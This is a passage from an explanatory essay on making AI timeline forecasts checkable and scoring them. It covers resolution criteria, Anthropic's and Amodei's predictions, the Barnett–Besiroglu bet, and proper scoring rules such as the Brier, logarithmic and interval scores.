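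Ord suggested saying that leading forecasters can't rule out an arrival before 2030 and think it will probably come before 2040. Another reader proposed giving the 25th percentile, median and 75th percentile, since families understand the 25th and 75th percentiles that American colleges publish for their students' test scores. The first reader guessed that more than 90% of people would find three numbers even more confusing than two.

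Here is how the invented forecaster from April 2025 could use each approach. The second row treats 10% as the cut-off for "can't rule out" and 75% as "probably".

| Approach | What the forecaster would say about AGI |
|---|---|
| One year | "2027" |
| Two dates in words | "We can't rule it out before September 2026, and it will probably come before February 2032" |
| Three percentiles | "25% by August 2027, 50% by April 2029, 75% by February 2032" |
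| One date with a probability | "About a one in three chance by the end of 2027" |

The two-date sentence is easy to follow and doesn't leave the listener remembering a single year. But it brings back the vague words that Sherman Kent had trouble with. A listener could take "can't rule it out" to mean 1% or 20%, and nobody could score the sentence later. Giving three percentiles solves both problems, but they take more effort to understand.

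For a question about the next two or three years, one date with its probability may be the best short answer. It is as short as a flat prediction, and it makes clear that the author doesn't expect the event by that date. It leaves out the long tail of later dates, which matters more to someone choosing a career than to someone deciding what to do before the end of 2027. People may still repeat the date without the probability.

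In a discussion of how to talk about AGI in public, one commenter argued that listeners drop words like "probably", so speakers should decide which simplified message they want people to remember. The commenter chose "AGI is near". An opponent replied that the most important listeners to persuade are those who can tell a good chance from a certainty, and that they will distrust a speaker who seems to know exactly when AGI will arrive. This reply is persuasive for a two-year forecast, because the same audience will be around to see the result.

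### What forecasters gain from being bold or vague

Tetlock collected thousands of predictions from hundreds of experts about the future of dozens of countries. He writes in *The problem with punditry*, published in The Jerusalem Post, that the results support sceptics who suspect that famous pundits are less accurate in the long run.

*Expert political judgment* (Tetlock, 2006) reports that experts who tended to argue in terms of "on the one hand" and "on the other" were less overconfident (a correlation of 0.37) and less prominent (0.28). Tetlock thinks the causes run both ways, since overconfident experts are more quotable and may also seek more attention. The correlation with prominence accounts for only about 8% of the variation, so fame is weak evidence against any particular AI forecaster.

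Tetlock uses "hedgehogs" for experts who interpret events through one big idea and "foxes" for those who draw on many. In WNYC Studios' *The guessing game*, he says that hedgehogs would be over-represented in a list of the most far-sighted predictions of the past 50 years, but that foxes do clearly better on average. Someone who hears only about the famous successes will therefore misjudge whom to trust.

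Contests can reward exaggeration even when the scoring formula rewards honesty. *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters* (Lichtendahl and Winkler, 2007) shows that a forecaster who wants to beat a rival as well as score well should typically report a probability closer to 0% or 100% than the one they believe.

*Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues, 2024) shows why, using a contest over a single event. Suppose the event has either a 30% or a 70% chance, with both equally likely. One forecaster knows which it is. The other doesn't, and so believes 50%. Whoever gives the probability closer to the outcome wins, and they split ties evenly.

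Suppose an event has a 30% chance of happening. If the informed forecaster answers 0% and the uninformed one answers 50%, the uninformed forecaster wins only if the event happens, or 30% of the time. The uninformed forecaster can raise that to 40% by tossing a coin to choose between 0% and 100%. The informed forecaster also gains from exaggerating. Against a rival who tosses a coin, an honest 30% wins half the time, but 0% wins 60% of the time. So both forecasters give extreme answers, although one believes the chance is 30% and the other doesn't know what it is.

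Monroe and colleagues show that having many questions in a contest can give a forecaster a reason to be vague, rather than removing this problem as many people assume. A forecaster who knows far more than everyone else, and whose rivals answer roughly honestly, can increase the chance of winning by moving towards their answers. If the informed forecaster believes 90% and the others say 50%, answering 70% can be better than answering 90%. This lowers the expected score but also makes the score vary less, which protects the lead. Monroe and colleagues compare this to a sports team slowing the game down when it is ahead. They also find that two forecasters will answer almost honestly if each is unsure enough about who is better and how the events will turn out.

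In public argument about AI, attention works somewhat like a prize. A forecaster looking two to three years ahead may have only one or two important predictions settled before people decide whom to listen to. This resembles the single-event contest, where an unknown forecaster has the most to gain from an extreme claim. An established organisation with a good reputation has more to lose and may prefer to stay close to the consensus. Fear of embarrassment also pushes forecasters towards vagueness. Lewis imagines someone replying "Sure, Nostradamus" to an exact-looking guess of 12%.

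A successful bold prediction may be poor evidence of skill. Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang argue this in *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (2010), using a formal model, two laboratory experiments and a *Wall Street Journal* survey of economic forecasters. Fang explains in NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball* that people who weigh all the evidence seldom predict extreme events, because such events are rare. People who overreact to striking news predict them more often, so they make up a large share of those who are right when one happens.

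Suppose there are 100 forecasters, of whom 90 are careful and 10 are excitable. The careful ones predict a boom in 1% of ordinary years and 5% of boom years, so they have some ability to predict one. The excitable ones predict a boom in half of all years, whatever the evidence. When a boom comes, on average 4.5 careful forecasters and 5 excitable ones will have predicted it, so more than half of those who were right come from the tenth of the group with no skill.

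The survey data, three years of quarterly forecasts of interest rates and inflation, fit this pattern. Warwick Business School's *Those experts heralded for beating the odds were just lucky* gives the example of Sung Won Sohn, one of the few who correctly predicted high inflation when the consensus forecast was low. Sohn credited a visit to a jeans manufacturer who couldn't keep up with demand for $250 jeans. In the two previous periods, Sohn had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55 forecasters.

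This argument applies to AI only when the successful prediction was a long shot on the evidence available at the time. Predicting a large rise in the METR time horizon sounds extreme to someone who hasn't followed AI, but it may only extend the measured trend. Predicting that the trend would suddenly become ten times as fast would be closer to Sohn's call. In either case, readers can learn little about a forecaster's judgment from one success without seeing the forecaster's other predictions, including the ones nobody remembers.

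## Wording a prediction so that it can be checked years later

Readers can compile a forecaster's record only if they can tell which predictions came true. Two people can agree on what happened and still disagree about whether it is what the forecaster meant. Resolution criteria are the written rules for settling such disagreements, and it is best to write them before anyone knows whom they will favour.

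The invented claim about 2,000 hours has a number and a date, but people would still argue about whether it came true. METR publishes a central estimate with a confidence interval, which can be very wide, and it might not test a December model until February. A company might let only a few chosen customers use its best model, leaving it unclear whether that model is "public". A tighter version settles these points in advance.

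| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Event | An AI model reaches the threshold on METR's 50% time horizon |
| Threshold | 2,000 hours by METR's central estimate, however wide the confidence interval |
| Deadline | The developer releases the model by 31 December 2028, and METR publishes the figure by 31 March 2029 |
| Judge | A named person with no stake in the result |
| Evidence | METR's own publications, not developers' claims or press reports |
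| Unreleased systems | They don't count; any paying customer must be able to use the model |
| If the measure disappears | METR's replacement counts if METR has scored at least three models on both measures; otherwise the prediction is void |

The claim needs one deadline for the model's release and another for METR's published measurement, because AI can pass a threshold long before anyone measures it. Without a publication deadline, nobody knows how long to wait for METR. If the publication deadline is the only one, a model that qualifies in November could miss it because METR didn't publish a measurement in time.

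Whether a forecast should count unreleased systems depends on its purpose. Someone worried about dangerous AI inside companies would want to count them, but outsiders usually can't check claims about them. A claim about public models only is easy to check, but a company can make it false by holding a model back.

Whether a prediction came true can also depend on the kind of task. In spring 2026, Greenblatt estimated in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* that AI had a 50% time horizon of between a month and several years on software projects that need few new ideas and whose results are easy to check. The best figure on METR's tasks at the time was about 12 hours. Greenblatt had expected a fourfold gap between the two but found one of about twentyfold, possibly much more. A prediction that "AI can complete a month-long software project" would therefore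 have been true for some projects and false for others.

### Anthropic's prediction of powerful AI

In March 2025, after the White House asked for advice on an AI plan, Anthropic wrote on its website that "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027". These systems would match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines and use every interface available to a person doing digital work. They would work on their own for hours, days or weeks, and control laboratory equipment and robots.

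Anthropic (2025) was more cautious in the submission itself, writing that such systems "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". Leaving out the word "early" extends the window to the end of 2027. But the company also wrote there, without qualification, that powerful AI "will be built during this Administration", which ends in January 2029. The website credited its version to an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, but he had written only that powerful AI could come as early as 2026 and might take much longer.

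Greenblatt tried to turn all this into one checkable claim in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, published in November 2025. He inferred from Amodei's description that powerful AI would be able to do three kinds of work:

- AI research and development, with almost no human help and at least about as fast as human researchers would manage
- nearly all the scientific research that people could do remotely at any single company or laboratory, in most relevant fields
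- the vast majority of office jobs that people can do remotely

The prediction requires AI to be able to do the work, even if companies haven't adopted it and there isn't enough computing power to do all of it at once. Greenblatt read "early 2027" as the first four months of the year but, to be charitable, allowed the first six. The prediction would be clearly false if, at the start of July 2027, AI obviously couldn't do "any of these".

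That phrase is also ambiguous. If AI could automate AI research but not most office jobs, one reader could call the prediction false and another could say it hadn't clearly failed. Greenblatt partly resolved this by treating the automation of AI research as the minimum requirement. He thought it would also be the easiest part to judge, at least for people who work at AI companies.

Outsiders might have to wait longer, because Anthropic never said that it or anyone else would release such a system. Greenblatt still expected strong public evidence to appear soon, through either a release or credible disclosures.

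Anthropic gave no probability, so he also had to guess how confident it was. He read "we expect" as more than 50%, and statements with words like "could" and "pretty well on track" as a substantial chance, perhaps above 25%. He read the unhedged claim about the current administration as maybe 80% by January 2029, which would fit either figure for early 2027. He settled on about 50%. This conversion could easily be wrong, since Kent's colleagues gave a single phrase probabilities ranging from 20% to 80%.

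The probability attached to a prediction affects how much people can learn from a miss. Greenblatt's own probability was about 6%. If Anthropic's was 50%, a miss would be almost twice as likely on his view as on Anthropic's, and a success more than eight times as likely on Anthropic's as on his. Greenblatt accepted that a miss alone shouldn't change minds too much, but he thought it was very important for the people who made the prediction to admit the miss.

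He based his 6% mainly on trends. METR's measure was on course to reach about 16 hours by the end of 2026, and he expected AI to do worse on real engineering work inside AI companies. Even after AI had automated that engineering, powerful AI might take another one to four years. Powerful AI would therefore probably arrive by early 2027 only if a breakthrough sped up the trend, and he thought such breakthroughs came about once a decade.

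Greenblatt wished Anthropic had also made predictions for 2026, so that people could check its view sooner. He sketched a timeline on Anthropic's behalf by compressing the one in *AI 2027* to about 60% of its length. In his timeline, AI would usually succeed at day-long engineering tasks inside the company by March 2026, two-week tasks by June and tasks of many months by September. By December, AI would have fully automated research engineering there.

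Progress in 2026 was faster than Greenblatt had expected but much slower than in the sketched timeline. Faisal put the METR time horizon for November at about one working week, two and a half times the 16 hours. In spring, Greenblatt thought the equivalent horizon on tasks inside AI companies was a half to a third as long. If that ratio still holds, it is now about two working days, a level the sketched timeline reached in spring 2026.

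Anthropic's leaders had also given later dates by then. In January, Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that powerful AI could be as little as one to two years away, or considerably further out. Axios' *Anthropic's warning to the world* (2026) quotes another line from the essay, in which he says it is no more than "a few years" away if exponential progress continues. Such phrases are hard to check because their deadlines move whenever someone repeats them. The "one to two years" ends in January 2028 if counted from January 2026.

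In May, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark wrote in *Automating AI Research* (2026) that he did not expect a frontier model to train its own successor autonomously in 2026. He put the chance at 30% for 2027 and about 60% by the end of 2028. The event he forecast is close to Greenblatt's minimum test. Even if the whole 30% fell before July 2027, it would be well below the 50% Greenblatt had assumed for Anthropic.

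In September, Amodei described models reaching "critical levels of capability" as still to come (PBS News, *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time*, 2026). As of December 2026, the prediction is therefore still open, with almost seven months left on Greenblatt's terms, but it will probably fail. AI now proves previously unsolved theorems, as Amodei's original description said it would, but the prediction comes true only if a system meets the whole description.

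### Who writes 90% of the code?

Amodei also said in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of the code in three to six months, and that it "may" be writing practically all of it in twelve. The six months ended in September 2025. Two months later, Redwood Research published Greenblatt's verdict that the 90% prediction hadn't come true, though the situation was "somewhat complicated".

Amodei's 90% prediction was hard to score because he hadn't said whose code he meant. Greenblatt thought AI probably wrote a majority of the code that Anthropic's staff committed (saved to a shared codebase). If that was the figure for one of the keenest users of AI, the figure for all the world's code must have been far below 90%. The claim was probably also false for Anthropic's committed code, though by less.

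AI wrote a higher share of the code in scripts that people use once and throw away. One request can produce thousands of lines of this code, so a count of every line written at Anthropic might have come much closer to 90%. The count also depends on who gets credit when a person rewrites half of what the AI produced.

By May 2026, Clark was reporting that the vast majority of people he met at leading AI companies and around Silicon Valley coded entirely through AI. Amodei's prediction looks roughly right for that group, though it came true some months late. Clark's remark isn't evidence either way about programmers in general. The twelve-month version is even harder to prove wrong, because "may" allows for either outcome.

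A checkable version could have read: "In September 2025, AI will produce at least 90% of the lines that Anthropic's staff add to its main codebase, not counting lines that a person rewrites first, according to figures that Anthropic publishes." This would be a fair test of the claim about code, but people mostly care about that claim as a sign of how much AI speeds up work. Anthropic employees reported a speed-up of only 20–40% while AI was already writing much of their code, so a prediction about productivity should use a measure of productivity.

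### When the measure changes

Even a carefully worded prediction can be hard to check later if somebody else controls the measure. In the AI Digest survey, 421 people forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. Epoch AI, a research group that helped analyse the results, reports that several measures changed during the forecast period.

A benchmark can change after someone has forecast a score on it. OSWorld tests simple computer tasks, such as adding page numbers to a document. In July 2025 its maintainers changed most of the tasks in an update called OSWorld-Verified, and they have since updated a tenth of the instructions. Another tenth of the tasks use live data from the web. People who had forecast a score on the original version got a result on the revised one.

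Epoch AI first gave the year-end score as 66.3% and later corrected it to 72.6%. The median forecast was 60%, so the correction doubled the error. It would also have changed a prediction of "at least 70%" from wrong to right.

In the survey, the starting score on FrontierMath came from OpenAI's own tests and the final score from Epoch AI's, which often produce lower scores. OpenAI's model o3 scored about 25% in OpenAI's tests and at most 18.7% in Epoch AI's. A forecaster who extrapolated from 25% was therefore using a starting score too high to compare with the final one.

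The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its risk rating for persuasion from medium to high, and the median forecast was 40%. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework, so the organisers left the question unresolved. They could have counted it as "no", since OpenAI never raised the rating, but that would have rewarded people who gave low probabilities even though nobody had learned anything about AI persuasion.

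A fallback clause should cover at least these points:

- which version of the measure counts, and when a replacement can stand in for it
- which later corrections count, and until what date
- who decides if the source stops publishing
- when the prediction becomes void instead of false

In the table for the 2,000-hour claim, a replacement measure counts only if METR has scored at least three models on both the old measure and the new one. Those scores would give the judge some basis for converting 2,000 hours to the new scale. If they implied very different conversions, voiding the claim would be better than picking one.

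*Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) has most of these provisions. William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen stake $60,000 against $240,000 from Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho. The first three win if, by the end of 2033, US economic output per person in some quarter is at least 15% above the highest level reached a year or more before that quarter. Because the comparison is with the earlier peak, a rebound from a deep recession doesn't count. The parties specify the government data series and count only humans as people, even if official statistics one day include AI systems in the population.

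If a release shows growth between 14.5% and 15.5%, the parties will rely on the government's third estimate for that quarter, and later revisions won't reopen the bet. If the government abandons the series, a neutral arbiter will decide, but the parties haven't yet chosen one. Leaving that choice until later is the weak point, because by the time they need an arbiter, each side may know which candidate would favour it.

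### Padded deadlines and ambiguous lists

The 2.75-year deadline for Ngo's predictions in *Clarifying and predicting AGI* includes a margin of about nine months. A reader could easily miss this hedge because it doesn't involve a word like "probably".

The extra nine months make each claim much safer. If an event has even odds of happening within two years, and its waiting time follows a lognormal distribution with a sigma of 0.8, it has about a 65% chance of happening within 2.75 years. If many such predictions come true, a reader may conclude that the forecaster was too cautious about AI, when the forecaster had published a later date than the one they believed.

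Ngo was open about the margin, so it is fairly harmless. It would still be better to publish the two-year date and write down the standard, because strict and lenient judges should then reach the same answer. A judge can also add a margin, as Greenblatt did when he gave Anthropic until the end of June.

The other hedge is that Ngo didn't say whether "more than 50%" applied to each item or to the whole list. If ten independent predictions each have a 70% chance of coming true, seven will come true on average, but the chance that all ten do is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%. For the whole list to have a 70% chance, each prediction would need a chance of about 96.5%.

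If an author lists ten predictions without saying whether to score them separately or together, the author can choose the better reading afterwards. If eight come true, the author can say that 80% of the list was right. If all ten do, the author can present the list as a single remarkable prophecy. Predictions on an AI list usually depend on one another, which raises the chance that they all come true, but that chance can't exceed the chance of the least likely one. The author should give a probability for each prediction, and a separate one for the whole list if it is meant to be judged as a whole.

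### A bet with the terms of a contract

A third option is to predict how many items on a list will come true. Barnett and Besiroglu did this in 2022 in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, a reply to a post that gave AI a more than 30% chance of becoming extremely dangerous within three to seven years. They listed seven achievements and offered to bet that no more than one would happen by a given date, at even odds for 1 January 2026 and at three to one in their favour for 1 January 2030.

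Four of the seven were results on mathematics, programming and general-knowledge tests, including a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The others were a very large training run, a robot that could wash and put away dishes, and a Tesla that made fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles.

The terms were unusually thorough. A public document had to report the test scores, and scores obtained by cheating didn't count. The robot had to make errors in fewer than 1% of trials, and a video counted only if it reported how often the system failed. If the parties disagreed about the robot, they would ask the first author of the work by email. The training run had to cost $1 billion at the lowest price offered by three named cloud companies, or exceed a stated amount of computation.

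The terms required a score of more than 80% on every one of the 57 subjects in MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark. When GPT-4 came out in March 2023, it averaged 86.4%, and one reader thought that this probably met the condition. Barnett doubted that GPT-4 had scored above 80% on every subject.

Tomás B. took the 2026 version of the bet, staking $500 against $500, and Nathan Helm-Burger took the 2030 version, staking $1,500 against $500. Barnett conceded on 16 March 2023 and Besiroglu on 23 December 2023, and both paid. Barnett didn't think he had lost yet, but he expected to, and thought any win would probably come down to a technicality. The bet therefore ended years before either deadline, and nobody applied the carefully written criteria.

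Barnett's terms were precise, but he still chose poor thresholds, which he reviewed one by one in a retrospective. He looked through the MATH benchmark and estimated that about 80% of its problems needed no real mathematical insight. The programming test accepted some incorrect programs. Computing power for training was doubling every six months, so that trend alone would meet the training-run condition in about three and a half years. The 100,000-mile threshold was less than most people drive in a lifetime. Only the dishwashing robot still seemed to him a sound choice. He had earlier told critics of the bet that it was "really damn hard" to come up with good bets about AI timelines.

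The counting rule also made the bet riskier for Barnett and Besiroglu than the list suggests. If seven independent events each have a 25% chance of happening, the chance that at least two happen is about 56%. Someone who thought every item unlikely could therefore still have had good reason to bet against them at even odds. General progress in AI would drive several of the items at once, which would probably lower the 56% somewhat.

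Some readers objected that the bet didn't test the post that prompted it, because someone who gives an alarming scenario a 30% chance can consistently refuse an even bet. Barnett replied that the seven achievements fell far short of AGI, so such a person should think them much more likely than 30%. The odds are also a poor guide to his own expectations. He thought he would probably lose the 2030 bet but took it because, at three to one, he needed only a 25% chance of winning.

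An exception to a prediction needs criteria as much as the prediction does. One commenter wanted to cancel the bet if the major AI companies deliberately slowed down. Another asked whether OpenAI had already done so by spending months testing GPT-4 before its release, and the first commenter wasn't sure. According to PBS News, Amodei argued in September 2026 that slowing down for a year or two could greatly reduce the risks of AI. Anthropic's prediction about early 2027 has no exception for a slowdown, so it would count as wrong if it didn't come true, whatever the reason.

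## Scoring probabilities, ranges and dates

Once a judge has decided what happened, a scoring rule can measure how good the forecast was. It is a formula that turns a forecast and an outcome into a number. If an event happened, a forecaster who gave it 95% was closer than one who gave it 60%, though both leaned the right way. Some authors write scores as rewards, but it is easier to treat them as penalties, where lower is better, as *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) does.

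### Scoring one probability

The most common rule for a yes-or-no claim is the Brier score:

Brier score = (r − x)²

Here r is the probability the forecaster reported, between 0 and 1, and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, while a forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way. A forecaster's overall score is the average across all their claims. Ann, Cleo and Ben, the invented forecasters who judged ten AI claims, average 0.16, 0.20 and 0.25.

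Published Brier scores for yes-or-no questions use two scales. One counts only the squared error of the probability given to "yes". *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) uses the other, which adds the squared errors for "yes" and "no" and so doubles every score.

A scoring rule is proper if forecasters expect their best score when they report what they believe. It is strictly proper if every other report has a worse expected score. To prove this for the Brier score, suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability p but reports r. The event happens with probability p, for a penalty of (1 − r)², and fails to happen with probability 1 − p, for a penalty of r². The expected penalty is therefore

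p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = p − 2pr + r² = p(1 − p) + (r − p)²

The forecaster can't change the first term, p(1 − p), which depends only on how uncertain the event seems. The second term is zero if r equals p and positive otherwise, so the forecaster gets the best expected score only by honestly reporting p.

Without the square, the penalty would be just the gap between r and x, and the rule would no longer reward honest forecasts. A forecaster who believes 70% and says so would expect a penalty of 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42, but saying 100% would lower the expected penalty to 0.30. Grading AI forecasts this way would encourage people to drop their hedges.

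Gneiting and Raftery show that a scoring rule can sound reasonable and still reward overconfidence. They studied 16,015 two-day forecasts of air pressure in the Pacific Northwest, each based on five runs of a weather model. The runs were too similar to each other, and the typical error was 1.55 times their typical spread. Gneiting and Raftery multiplied the spread by various factors and found which factor scored best under each rule. Under four proper rules, the best factors were between 1.62 and 2.41, so these rules correctly rewarded wider forecasts. Two improper rules scored forecasts by how much probability they had put at or near the true value. Under these, the best factors were 0.05 and 0.02, which would have made forecasts that were already too narrow at least twenty times narrower.

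### What it costs to drop the hedge

A flat assertion gives no probability, but a reader can score it as 100%. Setting r to 1 in the formula gives an expected penalty of 1 − p, which is (1 − p)² more than the expected penalty for the honest forecast.

| What the author believes | Expected score if they say so | Expected score if they assert it flatly | Cost of the missing hedge |
|---|---|---|---|
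| 32% | 0.22 | 0.68 | 0.46 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.21 | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| 90% | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 95% | 0.0475 | 0.05 | 0.0025 |

Dropping the hedge from a 95% belief barely worsens the expected score and makes the sentence shorter. Dropping it from a 70% belief gives an expected score of 0.30, which is worse than the 0.25 that anyone can get by saying 50% about everything. The two scores are equal at a belief of 75%. The 32% in the top row is the chance that the invented forecaster from April 2025 gave to AGI by the end of 2027, so announcing "AGI by 2027" would give that person a very poor expected score.

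These are averages, though. An author who thinks a claim is 70% likely but states it as certain will get a perfect score 70% of the time and look better than a colleague who wrote "70%". The penalty for overstating confidence only becomes visible over many claims.

Too much caution also raises the expected penalty. Someone who believes 90% but says 60% to be safe adds (0.9 − 0.6)² = 0.09, as much as someone who believes 70% but says 100%.

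The logarithmic score is much harsher on certainty:

logarithmic score = −ln(the probability the forecaster gave to what happened)

where ln is the natural logarithm. A 70% forecast scores 0.36 if the event happens and 1.20 if it doesn't. This rule is also strictly proper. A forecast of 100% scores 0 if the event happens, but if it doesn't, the forecaster gave 0% to what happened and the penalty is infinite. One such miss makes the forecaster's average infinite forever, however many later claims come true. On the ten AI claims, Ann averages 0.50 and Ben 0.69, while Cleo, who beat Ben on the Brier score, now comes last with an infinite penalty.

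The infinite penalty for a miss makes sense if "100%" means that the author would bet everything they own against a penny. People who write that something "will" happen by 2028 rarely mean that. A grader therefore has to replace 100% with a lower number before using the logarithmic score on flat claims. The penalty for a miss is 3.0 if "will" is taken to mean 95% and 4.6 if it is taken to mean 99%.

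The logarithmic score distinguishes small probabilities better than the Brier score does. If an event happens after one forecaster gave it 1% and another 0.1%, their Brier scores are nearly the same, at 0.980 and 0.998, but their logarithmic scores are 4.6 and 6.9. Gneiting and Raftery explain that the difference between two forecasters' logarithmic scores is the logarithm of the Bayes factor, a measure of evidence that here is the ratio of the probabilities they gave the outcome. For Greenblatt's 6% and the 50% he attributed to Anthropic, the scores will differ by 0.63 if the prediction of powerful AI fails and by 2.12 if it succeeds, which are the logarithms of the roughly twofold and eightfold ratios given earlier.

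Scores are directly comparable only if the forecasters answered the same questions. Someone who predicts only that the sun will rise will have a Brier score near zero. A skill score partly corrects for this by measuring the percentage by which a forecaster improves on a baseline forecast. With Ben's constant 50% as the baseline, Ann's skill is 36% and Cleo's is 20%. Gneiting and Raftery warn that skill scores are generally improper even when the underlying scoring rule is proper, although for the Brier score the gain from gaming them becomes negligible as the number of independent forecasts grows.

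A good average score doesn't guarantee calibration either. Cooke (2022), in *Rewarding Honesty vs Rewarding Accuracy*, imagines an expert who gives 50% to heads on each of 100 coin tosses and gets the same score whether 50 or all 100 come up heads. Likewise, a forecaster who gave 50% to each of 100 AI developments would score 0.25 even if all of them happened, which would show that the forecaster had badly underestimated AI. So a grader should publish the hit rates next to the score.

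### Which number a point forecast should report

For a forecast that is just a number or a date, the two usual penalties are

absolute error = |f − y|

squared error = (f − y)²

where f is the forecast and y is the outcome. They reward different answers. Under absolute error, moving a forecast date one day later saves a day of error if the event comes after it and costs a day if the event comes before it. That is worth doing as long as "after" is more likely than "before", so the best answer is the median. Under squared error, the expected penalty is (f − mean)² plus a variance that the forecaster can't change, so the best answer is the mean. (The Brier score is a special case. It is squared error for a quantity that is either 0 or 1, and the mean of such a quantity is its probability.)

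Here is what the invented AGI forecaster, who had a median of 4 years and a sigma of 0.8, would expect each summary date to cost:

| Date reported | Expected absolute error, in years | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Mode, May 2027 | 3.7 | 38.8 |
| Median, April 2029 | 3.2 | 29.5 |
| Mean, October 2030 | 3.4 | 27.2 |

Reporting the median gives the lowest expected absolute error, while reporting the mean gives the lowest expected squared error. If two people hold this same belief but one reports the median and the other reports the mean, a grader who uses absolute error will rate the first as the better forecaster.

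A simulation in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* shows that forecasters who ignore the evidence can outscore one who uses it correctly. Three people forecast a volatile asset's value on each of 100,000 days. Most values are small and a few are huge. A statistician knows how volatile the asset currently is and reports the correct mean every day. An optimist always says 5, and a pessimist always says 0.05. The pessimist has a lower average absolute error than the statistician, 0.96 compared with 0.97. The optimist wins if the penalty is the error divided by the forecast.

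The statistician's only mistake was to answer a different question from the one being graded. A fourth forecaster, who has the same knowledge but is told in advance that the penalty will be absolute error, reports the median instead and scores 0.86, well ahead of the other three. Tilmann Gneiting, who wrote the paper, wants to prevent this mismatch by having the summary or the penalty announced in advance. Most published AI dates come with neither, so a grader has to guess, and a wrong guess could change the ranking.

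For something that grows by doubling, such as the METR time horizon, it makes sense to measure errors in doublings. The invented forecast for the end of 2028 had a median of 4,000 hours. It would be off by 3,200 hours if the result were 800 hours, and by 16,000 if the result were 20,000, but in both cases it would be off by a factor of five, or about 2.3 doublings. Grading in hours therefore gives most of the weight to cases in which AI progressed faster than expected. The median, unlike the mean, is the best answer on both scales, so the forecaster doesn't have to change the answer to suit the scale.

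The mode is harder to score. Heinrich-Mertsching and Fissler (2021) proved in *Is the mode elicitable relative to unimodal distributions?* that no scoring formula always rewards a forecaster for reporting the mode of a continuous quantity, even if the distribution is smooth and has only one peak. The idea behind the proof is that two almost identical beliefs can have very different modes. For example, two beliefs might be almost flat from 2026 to 2036, one with a tiny bump at 2027 and the other with a tiny bump at 2033. Any formula gives almost the same expected penalties under both beliefs, so it can't reliably favour 2027 under the first and 2033 under the second.

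A grader can avoid the problem by using calendar years instead of exact dates. When the list of options is limited, a penalty of 0 for the right option and 1 for any other rewards naming the most likely one. But the invented forecaster gave 2027, the most likely year, only a 17% chance, and so should expect an honest answer to be marked wrong 83% of the time.

A forecast can also be counted as right if it is close enough. Gneiting describes a proposal from medical statistics to accept a predicted lifetime if the true one is between half and twice as long. A prediction of two months would then be right if the patient died after one to four months. Under that rule, the AGI forecaster's best answer is the median of 4 years, which has a 61% chance of counting as right, compared with 48% for the mode.

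### Scoring percentiles and ranges

A forecaster may also report a percentile other than the median, such as a date with a 90% chance of earlier arrival. The rule for these is quantile loss, also known as pinball loss:

quantile loss = a × (y − f) if the outcome y is above the forecast f

quantile loss = (1 − a) × (f − y) if it is at or below

Here a is the percentile written as a fraction, so 0.9 for the 90th. For a 90th percentile forecast, the loss is 0.9 if the outcome is one unit above the forecast and 0.1 if it is one unit below. Because of that 9-to-1 ratio, forecasters minimize their expected loss by choosing a value that the outcome is nine times as likely to fall below as above. When a is 0.5, the loss is half the absolute error in either direction.

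The agency that had to prepare for AGI faced this same loss with a = 0.1, so its best date was the 10th percentile.

A prediction interval consists of two percentiles, and the interval score grades them together:

interval score = (u − l) + (2/m) × (distance by which the outcome falls outside the range)

Here l and u are the lower and upper ends of the range, and m is the probability the forecaster gave to values outside it. For an 80% range, m is 0.2, so each unit by which the outcome misses the range adds a penalty of 10.

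Suppose that in early 2025 two forecasters, Dora and Emil, gave 80% ranges for the best FrontierMath score at the end of 2026. Dora said 20% to 60% and Emil said 30% to 95%. Dora's range still looked good at the end of 2025, when the best score was 40.7%, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*. This example uses 94% as the outcome, the level that models had reached by September 2026 according to Todd (2026), *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*.

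| | Range | Width | Distance outside | Interval score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dora | 20 to 60 | 40 | 34 | 40 + 10 × 34 = 380 |
| Emil | 30 to 95 | 65 | 0 | 65 |

Dora would have done better with a range of 0% to 100%, which would have been uninformative but received a penalty of only 100. Still, the narrow range wasn't foolish in itself, because Dora would have won by 40 to 65 if the outcome had been 45%. The two would have tied at an outcome of 62.5%.

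The multiplier of 10 makes an honest 80% range the best answer. If Emil raises the upper end of the range by one point, the extra width adds 1 to the penalty for certain, and the penalty for missing falls by 10 if the outcome is higher still. Raising it therefore lowers the expected penalty as long as the chance of a higher outcome is more than 10%, so Emil should stop at the 90th percentile. The same reasoning puts the lower end at the 10th. Padding the range beyond these points raises the expected penalty.

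Checking hit rates and widths separately can miss bad forecasts. Gneiting and Raftery compared three ways of making 95% ranges for 100,000 values of a simulated series. With all three, the ranges contained the outcome about 95% of the time. The narrowest ranges averaged 3.79 units wide and the next narrowest 4.00, so a grader looking for the sharpest calibrated forecaster would have picked the first method. But that method shrank the range to a single point when the series was hardest to predict. Its interval score, where lower is better, was 10.64, compared with 9.55 for ranges based on the true distribution. Someone forecasting AI could get a respectable hit rate in the same way, by giving wide ranges for easy benchmarks and a single number for AGI.

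### Scoring a whole distribution

The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, grades all the probabilities at once:

CRPS = ∫ (F(s) − 1{s ≥ y})² ds

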